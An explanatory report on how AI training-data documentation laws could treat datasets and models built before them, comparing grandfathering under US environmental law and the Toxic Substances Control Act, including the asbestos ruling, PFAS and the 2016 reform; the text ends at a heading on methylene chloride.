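# How Documentation Laws Treat Training Datasets and AI Models Built Before Them

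## Old datasets and models, and the options a new rule has

AI documentation laws require developers to record, and in many cases publish, the data they used to train their models. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products by others, to publish a summary of the training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes the official template for this summary. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose, among other things, whether they used synthetic (software-generated) data, but according to *Model Maps* (2026), they need not name the exact sources.

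Developers had built many datasets and models before either law applied. A legacy corpus is a dataset assembled before the documentation rule in question took effect, and a legacy model is one released before then. Lawmakers have to decide how to treat both, a familiar decision in environmental law. Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a rule that binds whatever comes later, as the US chemicals law of 1976 did for substances already on sale. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to Jim Crow voting laws, under which states set high barriers to voting but waived them for anyone whose grandparent had been eligible to vote, which in practice meant white citizens.

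### How a model outlives its data

A training corpus, or training dataset, is the text, images or other data a developer uses to train a model. For a language model, the developer first gathers web pages, books, code and reference works. Software removes duplicates and unwanted pages and cuts the rest into short pieces of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve later predictions. The developer then trains the model further on smaller, selected datasets to shape how it answers people.

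The product is a file of weights. Anyone with that file and the software to run it can use the model, copy it, or train it further into a derived model without seeing the corpus. The developer may no longer have the corpus. According to the law firm Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded in its 2025 report on AI training that discarding the data after training does not change the infringement analysis.

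Models memorise some of their training data and can reproduce it, so sharing a model may itself amount to distributing copies, as *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) argues. But recovering a few passages from a model falls far short of producing an inventory of its training data. Developers also cannot easily remove data from a trained model. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that "unlearning" methods often leave some of the information behind or damage the model in other respects.

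Old corpora also shape newer ones. To build the training set for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to select pages from a huge web crawl that most resembled Wikipedia, a collection of books, and the training data for the earlier GPT-2, which came from pages that Reddit users had linked to. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody measured what else the classifier discarded. Exempting one old dataset from documentation can therefore leave the record of a much newer model incomplete.

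### Provenance, datasheets and documentation debt

Provenance means where data came from, who made it, when and how it was collected, and on what terms. Artists and writers need it to seek credit or payment, and developers need it to judge what a model will be good and bad at. The best-known format for recording it is the datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) describes the datasheet as a set of more than fifty questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

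Even a good datasheet can mislead if it describes a mixed collection as a whole. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XTREMESPEECH, a dataset covering four countries, with documentation that the audit calls exemplary. Readers could not have told from the collection's data statement that agreement on the labels in its Kenyan part was low, with a kappa of 0.13 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

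Most datasets have never come near that standard. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 71.52% of 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and data, had no dataset card (the site's standard description). Popular datasets have documentation problems too. The most popular ones tend to be old, from years when documentation mattered less to the field, and *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that their maintainers had not updated the documentation.

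Bender, Gebru and colleagues called this backlog "documentation debt". They adapted the term from "technical debt", which programmers use for the maintenance costs that pile up when a team puts speed before quality. In their definition, a field incurs documentation debt when its datasets are "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc". The researchers recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more data than the budget could cover, which helps only with future datasets.

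Fabris and colleagues extended the term from single datasets to whole research fields and divided the debt into two kinds. They call it opacity when nobody wrote the information down, and sparsity when the information exists but does not reach the people who need it. Their example of sparsity is German Credit, which researchers use to test algorithms for sex discrimination even though published documentation shows that nobody can reliably recover a person's sex from the dataset. To reduce the debt, they wrote full datasheets for the three datasets most popular in fairness research. They judged that this method would not scale with limited resources, so they wrote short "data briefs" for the more than two hundred others, with corrections from 79 curators and practitioners. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) also documents an existing dataset,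 with a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of novels.

Records of a dataset disappear when links break and when people leave. Many image datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, so some of the evidence is lost whenever a page's owner moves or deletes it. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* that researchers often host datasets on personal or laboratory websites, without version control or permanent identifiers. Practitioners in a study that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised valued documentation partly because a departing colleague may be the only one who knows something about the dataset.

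According to Longpre and colleagues, repackaging does more damage than either. Developers bundle hundreds of datasets into one "dataset of datasets" and lose the original sources and licences because no standard field exists to record them. Teams also delete intermediate files, such as the raw download, the list of rejected pages and the filter settings, when they need the disk space. Systems that train continuously on incoming data may never have had one fixed dataset to describe.

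### Five options

A legislator has roughly five options for dealing with old datasets and models. *Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011) surveys how American environmental statutes have used most of these options.

The simplest option is permanent exemption. The Clean Air Act, the main US statute on air pollution, sets emission standards for new small engines and mostly leaves existing ones alone, so the owner of an old lawnmower may use it until it stops working. The equivalent for AI would permanently exempt every model released before a cut-off date from documentation.

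The law can instead exempt the item until somebody changes it. Berkeley, California, requires energy and water improvements in a home when the owner sells it or renovates at a cost of $50,000 or more. Such a trigger is easy to agree on but hard to define, because lawyers will argue about what counts as a change. For a model, they would argue over how much further training makes it a new one. Owners also have a reason to avoid the trigger, and they partly control whether it occurs. A regulator's decision can also be the trigger. Existing hazardous-waste sites operated under relaxed standards until the Environmental Protection Agency ruled on their permits. Because thousands of applications were waiting, the relaxed standards lasted for years.

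With a later deadline, the law rather than the owner decides when an old item must comply. Operators of underground storage tanks already in use by May 8, 1986 had until December 22, 1998 to upgrade or close them, and afterwards faced fines of up to $11,000 a day. Lawmakers can also phase a rule in with staggered deadlines, often starting with the most important items. But firms lobby for lenient deadlines, and enforcement slips. Huber cites a government estimate that more than a quarter of the tanks still did not comply.

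Immediate application gives old items no relief. According to Huber, disclosure rules typically work this way, imposing the same requirements on every firm in a sector, old or new. They escape the usual bargaining because compliance costs little when a firm can look up or measure the answer today, as a factory can with its chimney emissions. The precedent is weaker for documentation laws, which may require facts that a developer can't measure today, such as which pages a former employee filtered out six years ago.

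Withdrawal removes an item from the market, either through an outright ban or because its owner cannot meet the new rule. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased out existing oil tankers without double hulls on a schedule, but its new liability for spills applied immediately to every operator, including those of old tankers. Withdrawal is less effective for datasets because, as Hutchinson and colleagues note, deleting every copy becomes impossible once a dataset has been shared.

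### Why lawmakers spare old things

The most common argument for exempting what already exists from a new rule is fairness. A firm that built a factory relied on the law at the time, so changing the rules afterward seems unjust. Applied consistently, however, this principle would forbid any change in the law. It also rewards firms that did the legal minimum over those that anticipated the change. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, adds that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like other business uncertainties, against which nobody expects protection.

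Cost is the better argument. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, illustrates it with a factory that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago. A cheaper and more effective scrubber has since come on the market. Expected harm is H₀ with no scrubber, H₁ with the old one and H₂ with the new one, and the new one costs c. A factory not yet built should install the new scrubber whenever c < H₀ − H₂. The existing factory already has some protection, so switching reduces expected harm by only H₁ − H₂, and the factory must also pay a for removal and refitting. It should switch only if c + a < H₁ − H₂. Since H₁ is smaller than H₀, the law should sometimes require the new scrubber in new factories but not in the existing one.

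Shavell's argument for leniency requires that the earlier precaution be durable, like equipment. Where safety depends on repeated effort, such as how often staff inspect a tank, past precautions are no reason for leniency. His reasoning also applies only to rules that set a standard of conduct. Under strict liability, a party pays for whatever harm it causes, so owners already weigh the cost of refitting against the harm, and an exemption has no added benefit.

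Undocumented datasets only partly fit this model. The old factory had some kind of scrubber, whereas many legacy corpora have no record at all, so H₁ equals H₀ and documenting them brings as much benefit as documenting a new corpus. Shavell extends the argument to people who acted when no rule existed, but for data the argument then depends almost entirely on c and a, that is, on how much more it costs to reconstruct a record than to keep one.

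Politics probably explains more exemptions than fairness or cost does. Existing firms have lobbyists and employees who vote, and future firms don't. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, describes how legislators can take credit for a strict standard while placing most of its burden on factories that haven't been built. According to Huber, environmental groups have often accepted such exemptions because they preferred some progress to none.

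### What the exemptions did

The main objection to exempting old things is that it keeps them in use. Stavins explains this with a machine that earns net revenue NR a year and costs C(t) a year to maintain, where C(t) rises with the machine's age t. In a competitive industry, the owner scraps the machine at the age T when maintenance costs as much as the machine earns, C(T) = NR. A firm buys a new machine only if the discounted sum of NR − C(t) over the machine's life at least covers the purchase price M. A rule that applies only to new machines raises M. Firms then buy fewer machines until NR rises enough to cover the higher price, and the higher NR makes it worthwhile to maintain old machines for longer. If older machines pollute more, a stricter standard for new ones can temporarily increase total pollution.

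Coal-fired power plants are the standard example of exempting what already exists from a new rule. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 imposed costly sulphur controls on new boilers but spared existing ones until their owners modified them. Legislators expected the old boilers to retire after about 30 years, but Bialek and colleagues found that more than 40% of those active in 1977 were still running in 2018. Some would have lasted anyway, so the researchers compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for their characteristics and for state rules. The published version, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), estimates that exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. It puts the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion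 a year.

The evidence that old plants stayed in service longer is firmer than the evidence on total pollution, which is mixed. Huber cites a 1988 study that found 27% more pollution in states with such exemptions, and a 1993 study that found regulation made the plants older but still reduced emissions overall.

Exemptions also protect incumbents from competition, since a newcomer must pay for controls that its established rivals don't have to install. This gives incumbents a reason to defend the exemptions, which then become hard to end. *Billboards and Big Utilities*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes two Senate bills from 1998 that would have brought the exempt power plants under the rules for new ones, one of the bills within ten years, but Congress passed neither.

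None of this condemns every exemption. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, direct their criticism at exemptions without significant limits, and Shavell, who defends grandfathering in principle, faults the power-plant version because it lasted so long and let owners rebuild their plants substantially without losing it. The details of an exemption therefore matter at least as much as the decision to grant one, and four questions bring them out in any law on chemicals or data:

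- Where does the cut-off lie? A developer may collect a corpus, finish training on it and release the model in three different years, and the choice of event decides which models count as old.
- Who bears the burden of proof? Either the owner must produce the evidence to keep the item in use, or the regulator must produce it to restrict the item. Whoever bears the burden loses when there is no evidence.
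- What happens when information is missing? The law may accept a stated gap, meaning a declaration with reasons that the owner cannot supply the information. It may demand a reconstruction, or it may treat the gap as a breach.
- What ends the special treatment? A date can end it, or a change to the item, or a regulator's decision. The Congress of 1977 relied largely on boilers wearing out.

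## The 1976 US chemicals law that left existing chemicals in place

In 1970 the United States had separate laws on pesticides, drugs, food additives, and air and water pollution. These laws usually did not cover an industrial solvent or flame retardant until it had become a pollutant. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body, proposed a more comprehensive law in 1971. It reasoned that controls on discharges only deal with a problem once it has appeared (McLean, 2020, *Three Years After*).

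Congress took five years to pass the law. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) traces much of the delay to a dispute over whether companies should have to test their chemicals. The council's first draft required makers of new chemicals to show that the chemicals met test standards before selling them. Lawyers at the Department of Commerce removed that requirement, the Senate restored it and the House left it out again. The bill died in two successive Congresses. Political pressure returned in 1975, after a pesticide called Kepone poisoned dozens of workers at a Virginia factory. Industry representatives negotiated the details with Congress, and on October 11, 1976, President Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which contained no general duty to test.

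### A list of what was already on sale

TSCA required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to compile, within a year, an inventory of every chemical that companies made or processed in the United States, except products covered by other laws, such as pesticides, drugs and food. Existing databases used incompatible classifications, so EPA hired the Chemical Abstracts Service, which already ran a registry of known compounds, and published the inventory in June 1979. Each entry had a registry number and a structural formula. According to EPA's *New Chemicals and Existing Chemicals*, the agency listed the chemicals then in commerce without considering whether they were hazardous.

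The list determined which chemicals counted as existing, and companies could go on making and selling those without a test, a review or a deadline. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. TSCA authorised EPA to review these chemicals but did not require it to.

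A company that wanted to make a chemical that wasn't on the list had to notify EPA at least 90 days before production began. The notice gave the chemical's identity, expected volume, uses and likely exposures, plus any test data the company already had. EPA could restrict a new chemical if it "may present" an unreasonable risk, and could infer that risk from chemicals of similar structure. To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to show that it "presents or will present" such a risk, which EPA said required conclusive data on that particular chemical.

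EPA's review of new chemicals was also limited. According to GAO, only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data, so EPA mostly estimated toxicity with models that compared molecular structures. If EPA did not object and production started, EPA added the chemical to the inventory, which made it an existing chemical. About 20,000 new chemicals had been added this way by 2005.

Even so, the notices gave EPA some leverage over new chemicals. By 2005 it had taken some action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 that companies had submitted. In over 1,600 cases the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after hearing that EPA planned controls, and in over 1,200 EPA ordered workplace controls or testing. EPA acknowledged that it might control a new chemical while an older one of similar or greater toxicity stayed on sale without controls. Stavins described a similar pattern for machines,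 in which the extra burden falls on the replacement.

### The testing trap

Section 4 of TSCA gave EPA the power to make companies test a chemical, old or new. To use it, EPA had to issue a formal rule containing three findings:

1. Existing data were insufficient to determine or predict the chemical's effects.
2. Testing was necessary to obtain the missing data.
3. Either the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment had, or might have, substantial exposure to it.

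The third finding caused most of the problems. To show that a chemical might be dangerous, EPA needed some evidence of danger, and for most existing chemicals nobody had provided any. The legal scholar Lyndon, whom Creager quotes, calls this a Catch-22 because the agency had to show likely harm before it could order the tests that would reveal that harm.

The alternative, based on quantity and exposure, required no evidence of toxicity. But EPA needed to know how many workers and consumers came into contact with the chemical, whether they inhaled it or absorbed it through the skin, and how much they were exposed to and for how long. It also needed to know how much escaped into the environment, where it went and what became of it. EPA could not feasibly measure all this for thousands of substances, so it relied mostly on estimates.

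Industry representatives told GAO that EPA could also use section 8 to demand any test and exposure data companies already held, then use that data to justify a test rule. EPA officials objected that this meant writing two rules instead of one, and that the first alone could take months or years. A test rule under section 4 already took between two and ten years to finish. In 1994, officials estimated that each one cost EPA about $68,500 to $234,000.

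EPA could order tests on a chemical that "may present" a risk, which is a low standard. The legal scholar Kevin Gaynor argued in 1977 that one positive result in an Ames test, a quick laboratory check on whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, might meet it. But the safest course for a company was often not to test. A positive result could lead to an order for far more expensive tests, and companies had to tell EPA at once if they obtained information that pointed to a substantial risk. They had no general duty to look for such information, and generally none to report that a chemical had turned out to be harmless.

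Cost does not explain the missing data. A government analyst told a Senate hearing in 1983 that a simple mutation test cost $1,000 to $2,000, yet only 17% of new-chemical notices included any mutation data. Chemical companies had routinely used such tests on potential products since the mid-1970s. Creager cautions that outsiders cannot easily tell whether the missing studies were never done or were done but not shared.

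The gaps were just as wide for existing chemicals. In 1998 EPA looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies produced or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It checked for data on six basic properties that international experts consider necessary for a first screening. About 7% of the chemicals had data on all six, 50% had data on some, and 43% had none. EPA officials said the agency had even less information on chemicals with lower volumes.

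EPA tried to avoid making testing rules under section 4 by negotiating with companies instead. From 1979 it made voluntary testing agreements, until a federal court in New York ruled in 1984 that it could not substitute them for the rules Congress had prescribed. In 1986 it introduced formal consent agreements, which let it obtain testing without first finding risk or exposure, usually within a year. These agreements generally bound only the companies that signed them. In 1998 EPA launched a programme under which companies volunteered basic data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals, but by 2005 companies had still not agreed to supply data on about 300 of them. Even when EPA had data on a chemical, it still had to prove that the chemical's risk was unreasonable before restricting it.

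### "Least burdensome"

Section 6 let EPA restrict a chemical once it had found an unreasonable risk. The available measures ranged from warning labels to a total ban, but EPA had to choose the least burdensome one that gave adequate protection. It also had to publish an account of the chemical's effects, its benefits, the available substitutes and the economic consequences of the rule. If another law could deal with the risk, EPA had to leave the matter to that law unless it found that using TSCA was in the public interest. Courts had to strike down any rule that lacked "substantial evidence", a stricter test than they normally apply to agency rules.

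EPA tried out these powers on asbestos, a fibrous mineral then common in insulation, cement pipe and brake linings. By the 1960s scientists broadly agreed that it caused cancer. EPA started work in 1979 and, after a panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, concluded that asbestos was a potential carcinogen at every level of exposure. The final rule, EPA's *Asbestos* (1989), prohibited the manufacture, import, processing and sale of almost all asbestos products in three stages, due to end in 1997. EPA expected the rule to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money. The estimated cost was about $450 million to $800 million, an average of roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

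Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous. Its main objection was that EPA had compared only no further regulation with a complete end to asbestos manufacture. The five versions of the ban that EPA had considered differed only in their dates. The judges held that the agency should have started with the mildest measure, worked out the costs and benefits of each option, and rejected it before turning to a harsher one. EPA had never calculated how many lives labels or stricter workplace controls would save.

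The judges also criticized how EPA counted the benefits. EPA had counted only the lives saved over 13 years, up to 2000, and called any later ones "unquantified benefits". Asbestos diseases often appear decades after exposure, so this left out much of what the ban would achieve. EPA then cited the uncounted lives to justify bans that were very expensive for each life it had counted. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. Banning asbestos shingles would save a third of a life for $23 million to $34 million. The court allowed unquantified benefits to decide close cases, but not cases as lopsided as these.

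The average for the whole rule looked much better because nearly three quarters of the expected benefit came from brakes and other friction products. The court called the ban on these products the best-supported part of the rule and said it would have been tempted to uphold it if the dispute had been only about EPA's figures. But EPA had not examined the substitutes. A study it had commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers could not determine whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. Worse brakes might kill more people on the roads than asbestos killed through cancer. The most likely replacement for asbestos pipe was PVC, whose production involves vinyl chloride, a known carcinogen. The judges expected EPA to weigh credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous when somebody presented it, but not to test every substitute.

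EPA also made a procedural error. It had based its exposure estimates for some products on similar activities, but disclosed this method only after the hearings had closed, so nobody could challenge it in time.

Two parts of the ban survived. EPA could still prohibit asbestos products that American companies no longer made and future uses that nobody had yet thought of. Companies could keep selling most of the asbestos products already on the market, so the outcome repeated TSCA's original division between new and existing chemicals within a single substance.

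The court had sent the rule back for reconsideration, so EPA could have repaired its analysis and tried again. It didn't do so, and it didn't appeal. According to McLean, EPA issued no further section 6 rule on an existing chemical until 2019.

### Who was to blame for the asbestos defeat

Most commentators blamed the statute. They reasoned that if ten years of work and a 45,000-page record could not support a ban on asbestos, no ban on any other chemical could be supported. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling told Congress in 2004 that the process the court required "may well be impossible".

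Rothschild (2023) uses archival documents to dispute this in *Unreasonable Risk*. According to Rothschild, EPA lost years arguing with the White House budget office over whether it or the workplace safety regulator was responsible for asbestos. EPA then refused to fully quantify the harms or put a money value on the benefits. Rothschild argues that EPA could have justified the ban on cost-benefit grounds with the information it already had.

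The opinion gives this argument some support, because EPA chose to count costs and benefits only up to 2000 and to ignore the risks of substitutes. But better figures would not have removed its duty to estimate the cost of every milder option. That duty would also have applied to the next chemical, which would probably have had far less evidence against it than asbestos did.

The ruling also cannot explain why EPA had restricted so few chemicals in the fifteen years before it. Bergeson and Engler's *TSCA Chemical Safety* (2026) points to the agency's early workload: EPA was compiling the inventory, setting up the review of new chemicals, and writing rules on record-keeping, imports and exports, and existing chemicals were not a priority. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) adds that the law's high legal standards had discouraged EPA from regulating chemicals, and that the agency gave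 the law low priority.

### The record in numbers

Counts of the testing EPA required under the original law vary, mainly because some count rules and others count chemicals. Bergeson and Engler report 130 test rules in over 30 years, while GAO reports that EPA had required tests on 185 chemicals by 2005. Both can be right, since one rule can cover several chemicals. The counts also cover different periods. Creager gives about 200 chemicals for 1976 to 2009, and GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) reports that EPA had required tests on 34 chemicals since 2009, after it stepped up its efforts.

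| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals in commerce when reviews began in 1979 | about 62,000 | GAO |
| Share of these that EPA had reviewed internally by 2005 | about 2% | GAO |
| Chemicals under test rules by 2005 | 185 | GAO |
| Chemicals under consent agreements by 2005 | about 60 | GAO |
| Test rules in over 30 years | 130 | Bergeson and Engler |
| Existing chemicals or groups restricted by 2013 | 5 | GAO |

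The 185 chemicals covered by test rules are a tiny share of the whole inventory. That comparison somewhat understates the rules' coverage, because many listed chemicals were no longer in use. When the inventory stood at 70,000, EPA estimated that only about 15,000 were in commerce. The test rules covered little more than 1% of that smaller number. EPA also formally decided not to require tests on about 250 chemicals, in some cases because companies had supplied the data while a rule or agreement was still pending.

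The five restrictions amount to less than the number suggests:

- **PCBs**, oily liquids used in electrical equipment. Congress wrote the ban into TSCA itself, so EPA did not have to prove anything first.
- **Chlorofluorocarbons** as aerosol propellants. EPA banned non-essential uses in 1978 because they damaged the ozone layer, and dropped the rule in 1995 after it had banned them under the Clean Air Act.
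- **Dioxin** waste. The 1980 rule mainly concerned one company's site in Arkansas, and a rule under the hazardous-waste law replaced it in 1985.
- **Asbestos**, of which the court left only the parts described above.
- **Hexavalent chromium**, a carcinogen in water-treatment chemicals. EPA banned it from the cooling towers of air-conditioning systems in January 1990, before the asbestos ruling.

In almost thirty years under TSCA, the chromium rule was the only broad restriction on an existing chemical that EPA had justified itself and that remained intact.

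### Secrecy, and a listing that looked like approval

Data that reached EPA often did not become public. TSCA was supposed to make health and safety information public, but it also required EPA to protect trade secrets, and companies initially decided what to mark as confidential. They marked at least some information confidential in about 95% of new-chemical notices. If the chemical's name was itself a secret, EPA published the safety data under a generic name, and Creager notes that this made the data of little use to anyone.

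EPA had the staff to challenge only about 14 confidentiality claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of those. This suggests that many unchallenged claims would also have failed, but EPA deliberately picked doubtful ones, so the withdrawal rate is weak evidence about the average claim. A 1992 EPA study found extensive problems with inappropriate claims.

EPA also generally could not share confidential information with state agencies or foreign governments. When EPA and Illinois worked together to study the uses of such data, state regulators found toxicity information that helped them plan for chemical emergencies. They also found possible violations by companies that had reported information to EPA but not to the state. Confidentiality claims did not expire, although industry representatives told GAO they could accept having to renew them after five years or more.

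With so little public information, many people took a chemical's listing on the inventory as approval. Bergeson and Engler, who advise chemical companies, explain that grandfathering meant only that the law covered a chemical, and that EPA had not reviewed it as a condition of continued sale. Over the following decades, manufacturers built production processes and supply chains around chemicals that nobody had assessed. EPA recognised that people might also mistakenly assume old chemicals were safer than new ones because they carried fewer requirements.

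Because of this misunderstanding, more products and factories came to depend on listed chemicals, which raised the cost of removing them later. Under section 6, that cost counted against a restriction, so EPA's case for one became harder to make the longer it waited.

### PFAS

PFAS are some 15,000 synthetic chemicals that resist heat, oil, stains and water. Manufacturers first made them in the 1940s and used them in products such as DuPont's Teflon and 3M's Scotchgard. People call them "forever chemicals" because they break down so slowly. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* uses them as an example of chemicals that TSCA presumed safe and exempted from testing because they were already in commerce in 1976.

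PFAS are now in the blood of an estimated 97% of Americans and in about half of the country's tap water. Researchers have linked them to several cancers, reproductive harm and immune system damage. PFAS settlements exceeded $11 billion in 2023. Manufacturers began phasing out two of the most widely used compounds in the early 2000s, but EPA set drinking-water standards for six PFAS only in 2024.

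The exemption is only part of the explanation. It covered compounds already on sale, but any PFAS introduced later had to go through a new-chemical notice, which contained little data. TSCA also required companies to report evidence of substantial risk for both old and new chemicals. Documents from lawsuits show that DuPont and 3M had known of possible health problems for about fifty years while publicly maintaining that the chemicals were harmless. Relying on manufacturers to report risks works badly when they withhold what they know. Routine testing would have given EPA a second source of evidence.

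PFAS also show why the delay mattered so much. If a short-lived chemical turns out to be harmful, a regulator can reduce exposure by stopping production. But PFAS persist for decades and accumulate in living things, so most of the harm may already be irreversible by the time a regulator finds a problem.

### What can be said for the law

In 1976 EPA was six years old and could not have assessed 62,000 chemicals at once. Congress had good reason to start with new ones. The Senate committee behind the bill reasoned that controls cost less before production begins than after. Shavell later used the same refitting cost to justify leniency towards existing factories. In its 2005 reply to GAO, EPA defended its record by pointing to the new chemicals it had reviewed and restricted. But none of this explains why Congress set no schedule for assessing existing chemicals.

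Other laws also regulated existing chemicals to some extent, limiting what factories released into air and water, what workers breathed and how companies disposed of waste. While EPA was still drafting its asbestos ban, the workplace safety regulator tightened its own exposure limits. Rules under other statutes replaced the TSCA rules on chlorofluorocarbons and dioxin. But each of those laws dealt with one route of exposure, and Congress had passed TSCA because that was not enough. Even the Fifth Circuit agreed that EPA could use TSCA against a hazard that spanned many industries.

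Industry's main argument was the cost of testing. In 1971 its trade association told the Senate that animal tests for long-term effects could delay a product by three to four years and cost $200,000. At that price, testing all 62,000 chemicals would have cost about $12 billion. Screening each one with a $2,000 mutation test instead would have cost about $124 million, and the results could have shown which chemicals to study further. This screen would have missed many kinds of harm, including most of those now associated with PFAS, but it would have given EPA a starting point for its findings under section 4.

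A more fundamental defence concerns the burden of proof. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, notes that the phrase "unreasonable risk" occurs more than 35 times in TSCA and that EPA had to prove it in every case. Sachs wanted manufacturers to carry that burden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of this idea, argues that a rule against unproven risks cannot guide decisions, because banning a product creates risks of its own. The asbestos brakes illustrate his point. Sachs replies that a company can be required to prove that its product's benefits outweigh its risks, which keeps the comparison but makes the company responsible for it. American law already works much like this for new drugs.

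Drugs also offer some evidence that such a requirement changes what reaches the market. Creager cites a study in which 7% of marketed drugs tested positive for causing mutations, against 20% of commercial chemicals, a gap the researchers attributed to early screening by drug companies. A new medicine can usually bear higher testing costs than a cheap industrial chemical, so the rules for drugs would need changes to work for industrial chemicals.

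In 2005 GAO set out some less drastic options. Congress could set a time frame for reviewing existing chemicals and let EPA decide which to review first. It could also require companies to supply basic data as a condition of producing a chemical above a certain volume. Congress did not substantially change the law's treatment of existing chemicals until 2016.

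## The 2016 reform of the US law and its first ten years

By the early 2010s the chemical industry also wanted a new law. EPA was doing little about existing chemicals, so states had begun to pass their own chemical laws, and companies faced rules that differed from state to state. *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026) recounts that Senator Frank Lautenberg had introduced reform bills in five consecutive Congresses by 2012. After he died in 2013, two other senators, one from each party, took over. The House passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act by 403 votes to 12, and the Senate passed it by voice vote. President Obama signed it on June 22, 2016. McLean notes that he credited the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, with pushing hard for it.

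The industry gained some protection from state law. EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* explains that states generally cannot act on a chemical once EPA has restricted it or found it safe, and usually must wait while EPA is evaluating it. The Act also has its own grandfather clause, which preserves state restrictions already in place on April 22, 2016.

### What the Act requires for existing chemicals

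EPA first had to find out which chemicals on its inventory were still on sale. Companies had to report which ones they had made or imported in the ten years before the Act, and EPA marked those as active and the rest as inactive. Only about half were active, according to Marrapese and colleagues, which is roughly 41,000 based on the 2005 inventory of about 82,000. Inactive chemicals still count as existing ones, so a company that wants to bring one back to market has to notify EPA but does not need the review for new chemicals.

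EPA then ranks chemicals as high or low priority, which takes nine months to a year. A chemical is high priority if it may present an unreasonable risk because of its hazards and the ways people come into contact with it. EPA may rank a chemical as low priority only if the agency has enough information to rule out such a risk, so a chemical with too little data ranks as high. Under the 1976 law, a lack of data had kept a chemical from being regulated.

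EPA must complete a risk evaluation of every high-priority chemical within three years, or three and a half with an extension. It has to decide whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk under its "conditions of use", meaning the ways people make, process, use and dispose of it. EPA must consider groups who are more exposed or more susceptible than average, such as workers and children, and may not consider cost. It must have at least 20 evaluations under way at any time, and at least half of the chemicals must come from its 2014 Work Plan, a list of 90 candidates.

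If EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk. At this stage, EPA must consider the benefits and economic consequences of a restriction and whether feasible alternatives exist. But it no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure, a requirement that led a court to overturn most of its asbestos ban in 1991.

The Act also gave EPA the power to order companies to run the tests it needs for an evaluation, without writing a rule or first showing that the chemical might be dangerous. EPA must still support an order with good evidence. In July 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out an order for tests on a solvent, 1,1,2-trichloroethane. JD Supra's *Court Vacates TSCA Section 4 Test Order* reports that EPA had relied partly on documents it kept out of the public record, which the court refused to consider. *DC Circuit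 tosses EPA chemical test orders* (Borst, 2024) reports that this was the first time a court had interpreted the evidence standard for test orders. Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026) report in *TSCA Mid-Year Update* that EPA issued another order that October and then none up to June 2026. They expect no more until companies have submitted their existing studies, due in May 2027, on the chemicals next in line.

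Manufacturers pay part of the cost of evaluating a high-priority chemical through a fee of $4,287,000, shared among the companies that make it. Half is due within 180 days after EPA publishes the final scope, the document that sets out what the evaluation will cover. EPA ranked five chemicals as high priority in December 2024 and should have published their final scopes six months later. By June 2026 it had published none of them, so it could not yet collect the first instalments, about $10.7 million in all.

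Confidentiality claims now expire after ten years unless the company renews and justifies them, and the first began to lapse in June 2026. EPA must review every claim to keep a chemical's identity secret, and at least a quarter of other claims. Through these reviews, EPA has moved 1,109 chemicals from the confidential to the public part of the inventory.

All the deadlines for ranking, evaluating and restricting chemicals apply to EPA. A company may keep selling an existing chemical throughout the process, even if EPA misses them. EPA also still has the burden of proof, although it now has better means of getting the evidence.

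### Methylene chloride, from selection to final rule

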